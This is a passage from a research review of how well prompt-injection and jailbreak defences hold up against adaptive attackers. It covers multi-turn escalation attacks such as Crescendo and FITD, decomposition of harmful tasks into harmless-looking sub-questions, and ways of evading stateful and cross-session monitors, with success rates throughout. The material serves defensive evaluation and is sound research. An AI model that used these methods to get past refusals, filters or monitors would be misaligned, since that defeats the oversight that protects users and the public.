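That finding is a good answer to developers who claim that a defence stops determined attackers, but it is less useful to those choosing between several imperfect defences. The study's appendix shows that the defences differ. On Gemini, the prompting defences raised the median number of queries before the first successful attack from 13 to 14, while PIGuard raised it to 46. These medians exclude cases in which the search never succeeded. In one contest scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from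 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in nine to one in 250.

Whether 250 attempts are an obstacle depends on where the attacker makes them. Someone trying to jailbreak a company's chatbot has to send every attempt to the company, which may notice and ban the account. Someone preparing a prompt injection can often set up a private copy of the agent and its defence, practise on that, and send the victim only the finished injection.

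The contest figures are a rough guide at best, because they also reflect who took part and what they had already learned. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 44% of the time with Spotlighting and 29% without it, but the defence is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker.

### Later tests

Researchers have since repeated the exercise on other defences, and the gap between static and adaptive results has varied a great deal.

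*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests defences that it calls firewalls. The more effective one, the Sanitizer, is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 58% to 0%, and did nearly as well on most other public tests. The researchers then attacked it in three stages on one set of AgentDojo tasks, using each new stage only where the previous one had failed. The stages were a standard attack, then seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as harmless data, and finally a program that used knowledge of the defence to refine its attack over ten rounds.

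The Sanitizer's failure rate rose from 0% to 12.5%, and then to 30% after ten rounds of adaptive refinement. The rate for PromptArmor, a rival defence that detects suspected injections and deletes them, rose from 8% to 72%, and then to 75.5%. Most of PromptArmor's failures therefore came from fixed templates, and its earlier score of under 1% on AgentDojo was due more to weak standard attacks than to the lack of an adaptive attacker. Adaptive refinement caused more than half of the Sanitizer's failures, and ten rounds is a short search, so a longer one would probably push its failure rate above 30%.

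Web agents, which browse and click on a user's behalf, did much worse in a November 2026 test. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 deceptive pages, each with an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button led to a malicious download or a page the attacker controlled. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could use up to ten rounds of feedback to adjust the page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful step, for example by typing into a fake sign-in form.

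The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all defences. But the original, fixed pages had already succeeded about 80% of the time, because most of the defences barely worked. Adaptation made a large difference against the few that did. The success rate against SnapGuard, which relies mainly on a measure of how complex the screenshot looks, rose from 16% to 81% on agents that also read the page's code, and from 24% to 78% on agents that see only the screenshot. The rate against a defence that shows the agent worked examples of spotting a trick rose from 37% to 70% on screenshot-only agents, which was the lowest adaptive success rate in the test.

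One defence, a detector that the researchers retrained on their own attack pages, appeared to work, cutting the attack success rate to 0%. However, they seem to have tested it only on the fixed pages, without letting the attacker adapt to the retrained detector. It also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, which would make it close to unusable.

The same study supports the point about private practice. Pages tuned against one agent worked 84% to 95% of the time on two other agents, with no further changes.

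*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found smaller gaps between the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with a small Qwen model, and by only 11.5 percentage points with a small Llama model. The defences included MELON and MetaSecAlign, which the search by Nasr and colleagues had usually broken. Attackers described as adaptive vary widely in strength, so a defence's score against them means little without a description of the attacker.

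A weak attacker can make a defence look perfect. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, tested its models against an existing adaptive attack program. In most configurations the program never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness."

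The best current models still fail more often when an attacker persists. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Against another copy of Argon, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 66% at the full budget. The attacker also did better when it kept a database of strategies and updated it between test cases, as a persistent attacker would.

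### Defences outside the model

The most promising results come from defences that don't rely on a language model to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker program that tried to extract secrets from a model, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

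That is strong evidence, but only for a narrow task. A program can search an answer for a known secret more easily than it can detect dangerous advice.

Other designs limit what an agent may do. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction can't add new steps. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still listed it as unknown whether CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, would withstand a strong adaptive attack. It set out a protocol for testing this, which includes trying to forge the labels that mark where data came from and to persuade users to approve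 a harmful action.

### What each response gives away

Since much of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from reading responses, a defender can try to reveal less. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated how much this would help. They treat an attack as an attempt to discover an unknown fact, such as whether a certain input will get past the model's refusals, and measure how many bits of information about it each response contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each response leaks I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, the number of queries needed is roughly

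$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

Halving the information leaked per query doubles the number of queries an attacker needs. For a 1% chance of failure, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits in total, which takes about 66 queries at a tenth of a bit per query, or about 660 at a hundredth of a bit.

Kaneko and Baldwin present this as a strict minimum, but it can't be one in every case. A response that reveals a yes-or-no fact with certainty carries one bit, and the attacker needs only one query to get it, however small ε is. The formula works better as an approximation for weak, noisy signals, which make up most of what an attacker sees.

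Experiments on seven models fit the approximation well. Adaptive attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Adding token probabilities reduced that to about 100, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Attackers who prepared all their queries in advance gained almost nothing from the extra information, because they had no way to use it.

The value of each signal also depends on the attack. Nasr and colleagues found that token probabilities did not help their search program. They relied instead on the system's written output, which a second model scored from 1 to 10. They noted that if the program had received only a success-or-failure result, it would have searched almost at random.

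If an attacker learns only whether an attempt was blocked, each result carries at most one bit of information on average, and far less if nearly every attempt fails. When 999 of 1,000 attempts are blocked, the average is about 0.01 bits. A refusal that explains which part of the request was unacceptable gives the attacker something to change. A filter's confidence score is even more useful, because the attacker can see whether a small edit brought the request closer to passing.

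Many of the published tests gave the attacker detailed feedback from the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filters' confidence scores, and Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the web defences' explanations. A service that always returned the same short refusal would slow both attackers down, but honest users wouldn't know why it had refused them. Hiding the model's reasoning inconveniences users less, but it isn't enough on its own. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was hidden, and the attacker still broke through in 34% of cases.

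White-box access removes these limits. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave attackers full access to two small, older models and to the detectors guarding them. Four existing detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks tailored to them. The researchers' own detector, which follows how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, caught 76% on one model and 85% on the other. It may be harder to fool, but so far only its designers have attacked it.

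At the other extreme, an attacker with enough queries can succeed even when each one reveals only whether the system blocked it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced that it had beaten classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the automated attack took months to develop, but running it took only $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. These query counts are up to a thousand times the limit Nasr and colleagues set for their search. The OpenAI test used accounts that were exempt from bans, and AISI expects an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many flags.

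## Do long conversations wear down a model's refusals?

The attempts counted so far were mostly separate requests. Within a conversation, the model reads the text left by every earlier attempt before writing its next answer. Persistence might therefore make each try more likely to succeed, besides giving the attacker more tries. Several studies report large effects of this kind, but most changed other things along with conversation length, such as the number of tries, the attacker's skill or the judge.

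### How earlier messages shape the next answer

Unless a product has a separate memory feature, the model's only record of a conversation is the text itself. A turn consists of one user message and the model's reply. At each turn, the chat software gives the model the whole exchange so far together with the new message:

$$r_t = M(H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

Here q_t is the user's message at turn t, H_{t−1} is the history of earlier messages and replies, and r_t is the new reply, which joins the history for the next turn. If the model accepts a user's stated reason for asking or partly answers a harmful question at turn 2, that reply is still part of its input at turn 20. Because models tend to continue a text in the way it has begun, earlier cooperation can make further cooperation more likely. Earlier refusals also stay in the history and can make further refusals more likely.

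Experiments on ordinary tasks show that a model's earlier replies can affect what it writes later. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded at 90% of 48 tasks when researchers left its earlier replies out of the input, and at 69% when they left them in. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that replacing earlier replies with neutral text had almost the same effect whether the replacement was short or as long as the original. This suggests that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the conversation.

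In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much conversation history helps an attacker get harmful requests answered. A second model wrote the user's side of each conversation, for up to seven turns. Against Llama 3 8B, this attack succeeded on 94% of 100 requests. When the researchers removed the history, so that the model saw each message alone, the success rate fell by 25.5 percentage points. History clearly helped the attack, but it still succeeded on more than two thirds of the requests when the history was removed.

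The researchers also kept the final message fixed and changed what came before it. Shuffling or cutting the earlier turns made the model less likely to comply. Inserting a refusal had the same effect, especially when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening exchange.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked how far the same model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal, and found that it fell abruptly rather than gradually. The value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack and about −0.01 by the third. There was hardly any conversation history after one turn, so most of the drop probably came from how the attack presented the request.

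### People against programs

Much of the concern about long conversations goes back to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. The test covered 240 HarmBench behaviours. Each person had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, and up to three people could try the same one, each starting from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it.

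The red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours against Cygnet, a defence whose designers had reported that automated attacks succeeded 0% of the time. On the other three defences, their success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, and 92% of them used more than one turn.

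These results showed that a near-zero score against automated attacks did not guarantee that a model would resist people. They did not show that conversation caused the difference, and Li, Han and colleagues warned against comparing the figures directly. The automated attacks used a single turn, although some had access to the model's internals. The people had only the chat window, but they could hold long conversations, send any number of messages within the time limit and choose among three randomness settings. The figure for automated attacks on Cygnet also came from another paper with a different set-up. The researchers suggested limiting people to one turn in a future experiment, which would help to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the attacker's skill.

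### Fifty replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis removed human skill from the test by running two copies of the same model against each other, one as the assistant and one as a user who keeps pursuing a harmful goal. They tested three fairly small open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

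The study measures conversations by depth, which counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, both sides wrote two alternatives at every step, which produced 2,048 complete conversations by depth 11. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds. A full tree to depth 101 was infeasible because the number of branches doubles with every message, so they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

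| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The average share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to 31% by the 51st. About 70% of the decline therefore happened within six replies, a length that many multi-turn tests already cover. Longer tests would also measure the rest of the decline, which was much slower.

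Salmani and Lewis set out only to show that such a decline can happen, and they did so with two requests and three small models. Their results don't show how common it is or whether the leading commercial models behave the same way.

The cause is also uncertain. The classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis took this as a sign that the conversation history was affecting the replies, but they point out that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. The study had no controls in which the harmful request followed a long harmless chat or the simulated user started over in a new chat, so they don't claim that length alone made the replies less safe.

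Part of the decline could come from errors by the judge. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may be influenced by the increasingly hostile text around an answer. If so, it would wrongly flag more answers late in a conversation than early on. Such classifiers can have high error rates. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of Llama Guard with human reviewers and found that it flagged 60% of the harmless answers from one small DeepSeek model, but none of those from GPT-4.1-mini.

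Even with a perfect judge, the share of unsafe replies would not measure an attacker's chance of getting usable help. Each conversation continued after the first unsafe reply, and the figures at depth 101 describe only the last reply. On average, 69% of those last replies were unsafe, so at least 69% of the conversations contained an unsafe reply. The table therefore understates how often the classifier flagged something in a conversation. It probably overstates how often an attacker would have gained anything, because the classifier didn't measure whether an unsafe reply was correct or detailed enough to be useful.

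### Repeating a request or building up to it

A user who persists can repeat the same request or lead up to it gradually. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Asking once succeeded 24% of the time on average. Repeating a refused request in the same conversation, with minor rewording, succeeded 27% of the time. Conversations of similar length that started on safe topics and escalated towards the request succeeded 73% of the time.

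The gain from repetition was tiny, unlike the large gains from resubmitting a request hundreds of times. One difference is that this test allowed only a few tries. Another is that the earlier attacks started a new chat each time, whereas here each repeated request followed a string of refusals. The experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier refusals in a chat make another more likely. An attacker who only repeats the question may therefore do worse in one long conversation than in a series of new ones.

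Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also varied the order of the messages on seven small models while keeping the number of turns the same. Conversations that became steadily more harmful succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 60% for those with the messages in random order. Repeating mildly harmful messages before the final request succeeded 77% of the time, so escalation was the most effective pattern, but the others often worked too. Results varied widely between models. On Mistral, the random order succeeded as often as the escalating one, but on the smaller Vicuna model it succeeded only a quarter as often.

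The comparison with repetition used an escalation method called FITD, short for "foot in the door". The size of FITD's advantage is somewhat uncertain because its measured success depends heavily on who judges the answers.

### The same attacks under the same rules

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested FITD and four other multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Earlier papers had tested each method with its own budget and definition of success. MT-JailBench first ran the methods with settings close to the originals, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. It then limited every method to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

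The researchers also applied two standards of success. One used each method's own judge, and the other required three different judges to all count an answer as a success. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Method | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 50 exchanges, three judges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
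| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With the original settings, CoA looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo. Under the shared rules, Crescendo rose from last place to second and CoA fell to third. Crescendo came first on the other three target models.

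FITD lost less than six points when its budget shrank, but 59 points when all three judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. XTeaming lost more from the smaller budget, because it normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails. Requiring all three judges to agree may discard some real successes, so the last column may not show the true rate. Still, a 59-point difference between judges reading the same answers is larger than most effects that multi-turn studies report.

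Zhang, Wei and colleagues then tested which parts of an attack mattered most. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced one component at a time with its equivalent from another method. The component that writes the messages made the biggest difference. The components that reword failed messages and decide when to continue or start over had moderate effects. The two most successful methods, Crescendo and XTeaming, both write each message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This fits the evidence that attackers gain a great deal from reading responses, although the experiment did not test that feature separately from the rest of the message-writing component.

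XTeaming works through a prepared list of different strategies, whereas Crescendo uses one fixed strategy. To find out how much this variety helps, the researchers ran each method's message writer repeatedly, keeping the other components the same. Crescendo's message writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming's caught up more slowly. In the end, random variation in how a single strategy played out helped about as much as a list of deliberately different strategies. Some of the success that seems to come from sophisticated planning may instead come from repeated tries.

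Results for newer models raise the same question. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran XTeaming for five turns and, if the attack failed, continued the conversation for five more.

| Model | Success after 5 turns | Success after up to 10 turns | Most that two separate 5-turn attempts could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42% |
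| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 71% |

The last column applies the repetition formula to the five-turn success rate. The result is an upper limit because some requests are harder than others. For all three models, the success rate in longer conversations stayed below that limit. Extra tries alone could therefore explain the whole increase, so these figures don't show that the models' refusals weakened.

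### Conversations against single prompts

MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks with one another, so it can't show whether a conversation works better than the same number of single requests. Song and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the 10,389 scripted conversations in their benchmark, each two to six turns long, with single-turn prompts for the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

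That comparison favours the conversations. One program wrote the single prompts, while the team trained other programs over several rounds to write the conversations. The team also tested the conversations on several models and kept those that worked well, but did not select the single prompts this way. Keeping the strongest attacks is reasonable for a benchmark, but the resulting gap reflects training and selection as well as the extra turns.

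The measured success rate also depends on the judge here. Against a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard judged 83% of the MultiBreak conversations successful, while GPT-4o-mini judged 27% successful. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, allowing ten tries per conversation raised the rate from 27% to 78%. Repetition raised the rate more than adding turns did in any category, even though the user's side of each conversation was a fixed script.

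Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence in the other direction in *One-Shot is Enough*. They used fixed formatting rules to condense each of the 537 successful conversations that Li, Han and colleagues had collected from human red teamers into a single prompt. The condensed prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time on four models, up to 17.5 percentage points more than the original conversations. This would be surprising if the attacks depended on wearing the model down over several turns, because the condensed prompts contained none of the model's earlier replies.

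This comparison favours the single prompts. Ha and colleagues condensed each conversation in three ways and counted only the most harmful answer, so the single-prompt side had three tries. They also replayed the original messages, which people had written in response to other models, so nobody could adapt them to the new models' replies. The result shows that many jailbreaks can work without a conversation once someone has found the right content, but not that an attacker could have found that content without one.

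Wei and colleagues tested this distinction by replaying only the attacker's last few messages from successful attacks in a new chat, where the model wrote fresh replies. On average, about the last half of the messages were enough to get as far as the full conversation had (51% in the 111 successful five-turn attacks). In most of the successful two-turn attacks, the final message was enough by itself. The researchers note that the earlier messages may still have helped the attacker discover what to ask later.

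A conversation can help an attacker by changing the model's input and by teaching the attacker which approaches work. The attacker keeps that knowledge after opening a new chat, so ending long conversations would remove only the first benefit.

Studies that compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks have not found either to be consistently more effective. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to manipulate another and reported peak success rates of 73.1% for single-turn attacks and 77.4% for multi-turn attacks. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that the better format depended on the task and the model, though later turns exposed failures that the first turn had missed.

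### What a fair comparison must hold equal

In a fair test, researchers would choose the harmful goals before running any attacks, since a list built from successful conversations favours the methods that worked in them. The same attacker, whether a person or a program, would then pursue each goal through both long conversations and single requests, with the same feedback in each format. An attacker sending single requests should be able to read a refusal and try a revised request in a new chat, because otherwise only the attacker in a long conversation could adapt.

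The budget should include every message sent to the target, including failed drafts, retries and restarts. With 50 messages per goal, for example, an attacker could hold one 50-turn conversation or ten five-turn conversations, or send 50 single requests. If the 50-turn conversation worked best, that would be good evidence that the accumulated history helps the attacker. If the ten short conversations worked just as well, limiting conversation length would offer little protection. Researchers should also report the number of tokens, because the model processes the growing history at every turn.

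The test needs further controls to separate the effect of length from that of content. One control could put a harmless conversation of the same length before the harmful request. If this weakened refusals as much as the hostile conversation did, length would be the likely cause. If only the hostile conversation weakened them, the cause would be what the attacker and the model had written. Another control could keep the attacker's messages but replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text.

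The same judge should grade answers from both formats, without seeing the surrounding conversation. People should check a sample from each format for answers the judge wrongly counted as successful attacks. The judge should also grade the same number of answers from each format, since every extra answer is another chance for a false success.

The test also needs enough goals. With 159 HarmBench behaviours and success rates near 50%, two independent groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the two formats goal by goal would usually lower that threshold. By this standard, many of the differences between published attacks are too small to rank them.

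Finally, testers should apply the same safeguards to long conversations and to separate single requests. A monitor can read a 50-turn conversation as a whole, but it can recognise 50 single requests as one campaign only if the defender links them. An attacker who gains nothing from a long history may therefore prefer separate chats.

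## Can an attack spread over many sessions be detected?

Separate sessions help an attacker most when no single message needs to look harmful. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. For example, someone who wants a remote job under a false identity can ask for a cover letter in one session and rehearse interview answers in another, as honest applicants do.

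A jailbreak has to get a forbidden answer out of the model. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that in a decomposition attack, every answer can be permissible, and the harm appears only when someone combines them. This can happen on the attacker's own computer, where the defender can't see it. A stateless defence, which judges each request separately, therefore has little evidence of an attack. A stateful defence, which keeps a record across requests, can do better if its record covers enough of the pieces and it can tell them apart from questions asked by students, nurses and security engineers.

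### How much the attack helps

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how much decomposition helps an attacker and how easily a defender can detect it. In its test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, the attacker combines a weak model on their own machine, which refuses nothing but lacks the knowledge to do the task, with a strong commercial model that has the knowledge but refuses. The weak model turns the task into sub-questions, the strong model answers the ones it doesn't refuse, and the weak model works out a final answer from the replies.

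The measure of success is misuse uplift, the amount the strong model adds to what the attacker could already do:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

Existing tests could not measure this. Most models, including fairly weak ones, scored over 80% with a simple jailbreak on the parts of HarmBench about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, so a strong model had little to add. Another test, WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so an attacker had nothing to get around.

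Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and passed about 4,800 candidates through three filters:

- Three strong models had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Two weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions on biology, along with a smaller set on cybersecurity.

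The table shows scores on the 50 biology questions. Each attack could make 12 calls to the strong model per question. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods, and the last column gives decomposition after the researchers trained the weak model to split questions better.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
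| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The questions are multiple-choice, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-5's 1.3% reflects how often it refused and does not measure its ability to answer the questions. The two Claude models' direct scores are low partly because Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a Claude model had refused.

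Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. It beat the best jailbreak there by 32 points, even though GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions and refused the rest. Decomposition also beat the best jailbreak by 12 points on o3, but on the other five models the two were close or the jailbreak did better. With only 50 questions, the choice of questions could easily explain differences of a few points, but the gap on GPT-5 is much too large for that.

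The uplift from GPT-5 is smaller than it looks in the table. The weak model scored close to 25% on its own, so the uplift as defined above is about 25 points. The 49-point rise from 1.3% to 50.6% compares two ways of using GPT-5, and an attacker who got nothing from GPT-5 could still have guessed. Most of the remaining gain does seem to come from GPT-5's knowledge, because the weak model scored only 28% to 33% when it answered its own sub-questions. Splitting also lowered scores on ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer when asked directly, so it isn't simply a better way to solve problems.

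Uplift also depends on which model the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models as the weak model. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way, although a Qwen3 model had also helped to set the answer key. As open-weight models improve, an attacker gains less from splitting up questions to get help from a guarded model. Brown and colleagues reply that a guarded service may still be faster, have better tools or be stronger at particular kinds of reasoning, none of which a multiple-choice test measures. The test also doesn't show whether a correct answer would help anyone carry out a biological attack.

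### From suspicious prompts to suspicious users

To test detection, Brown and colleagues mixed sub-questions from their refused biology questions, which they counted as harmful, with sub-questions from WMDP, which they counted as harmless. A classifier scored how harmful each prompt looked.

They report the results as AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts a detector catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the detector's threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

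The classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on decomposed ones. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the test data, which assumes that the defender has examples of the exact attack. This raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreak prompts and 0.76 for decomposed ones. The harmless prompts in the test were also about hazardous biology, which made them hard to distinguish from the attacks. Most real traffic is about other things and would be easier to distinguish, but the users a company most wants to avoid banning by mistake ask questions much like these harmless prompts.

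Judging users instead of individual prompts gives the detector more evidence. The simplest way is a rolling window, in which a language model reads as many of each user's most recent prompts as fit in its input, about 30 in this test. This worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but failed when the attacker sent many harmless questions in between, because these pushed the earlier harmful prompts out of the window.

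Brown and colleagues replaced the window with a buffer that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, as scored by the trained classifier, however old they are. A second model reads these prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service refuses the user's later requests. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small second model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B.

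Suppose an attacker sends 400 prompts, 12 of which belong to a harmful task. A window of the last 30 prompts would contain about one of the 12. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves and its AUC is 0.76, a buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts would contain about four. That is enough to suggest a pattern, but the other 26 would be harmless prompts that look suspicious, and each additional harmless prompt could push a harmful one out of the buffer.

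Dilution still weakened every version that Brown and colleagues tried. When they set the buffer to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of its alarms were false. They call these figures false-positive rates in their appendix, but the figures are shares of alarms, not of harmless users. The figures hardly changed as harmful prompts fell from one in ten to one in 4,000, while the per-prompt classifier became useless. This apparent resistance to dilution is hard to interpret. If nobody sent more than 400 prompts, as in the main experiment, fewer than one attacker in ten would have sent even one harmful prompt at the rate of one in 4,000, so the detector would have had almost nothing to find.

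### The idea began with images

Stateful detection is older than chatbots with safeguards. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers run as online services. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels has to use trial and error to find a change that fools the classifier, which takes thousands of nearly identical pictures. The sequence looks suspicious even though each picture looks innocent on its own.

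Chen and colleagues' system keeps a history for each account. It converts every new picture into a short list of numbers, with similar numbers for pictures that look alike. It then measures the average distance to the 50 nearest pictures in the account's history. If the distance falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

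The researchers measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would lose to detection. One standard attack succeeded every time, but set off an average of 288 detections first. The best attack they designed against their own system disguised each picture before submitting it. It succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 detections. Attackers could therefore still get past the defence, but would lose roughly 100 accounts for each success.

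An attack is expensive only if accounts are hard to get. Later systems were designed for attackers who can get them easily. Blacklight, for example, compares each picture with those from all users and rejects close matches, so opening a new account doesn't reset the comparison. The Blacklight paper reports that none of the existing attacks tested succeeded.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised the attack success rate from near 0% to almost 100% on four stateful defences, including Blacklight, with all the defences switched on throughout. They used each defence's rejections or bans to learn how similar queries could be before being flagged, then made their queries different enough to avoid detection. A defence that keeps records of queries can therefore still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

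Tightening the similarity threshold also has a drawback. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of these systems can detect, and analyses how the trade-off between detection and false alarms affects an attack's progress.

Some attacks on language models leave the same sort of trail. The automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026 took at least 660,000 queries and was flagged many times, which is why AISI advised developers to monitor traffic in batches. Decomposition leaves a much fainter trail. The attacks on GPT-5 used at most 12 calls per question, and the sub-questions of one task don't have to resemble each other, so a monitor has to use their meaning to link them.

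### Reading everything is not enough

Current models can read very long inputs, so an obvious solution is to give a monitor the complete log and ask whether it contains an attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with two alternatives on CSTM-Bench, a benchmark published in April 2026.

The benchmark simulates AI agents working in seven roles, such as customer support or software operations, each with written rules on what the agent may do. It has 26 attack scenarios, each spread over several sessions and mixed with harmless work. In one, the agent lists files, reads a configuration, summarises it and sends a "report" outside the company, with each step in a separate session. In another, many innocent questions together reveal a company's internal structure. Another 28 scenarios contain no attack. Half of these are ordinary work, and half have a pattern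 that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

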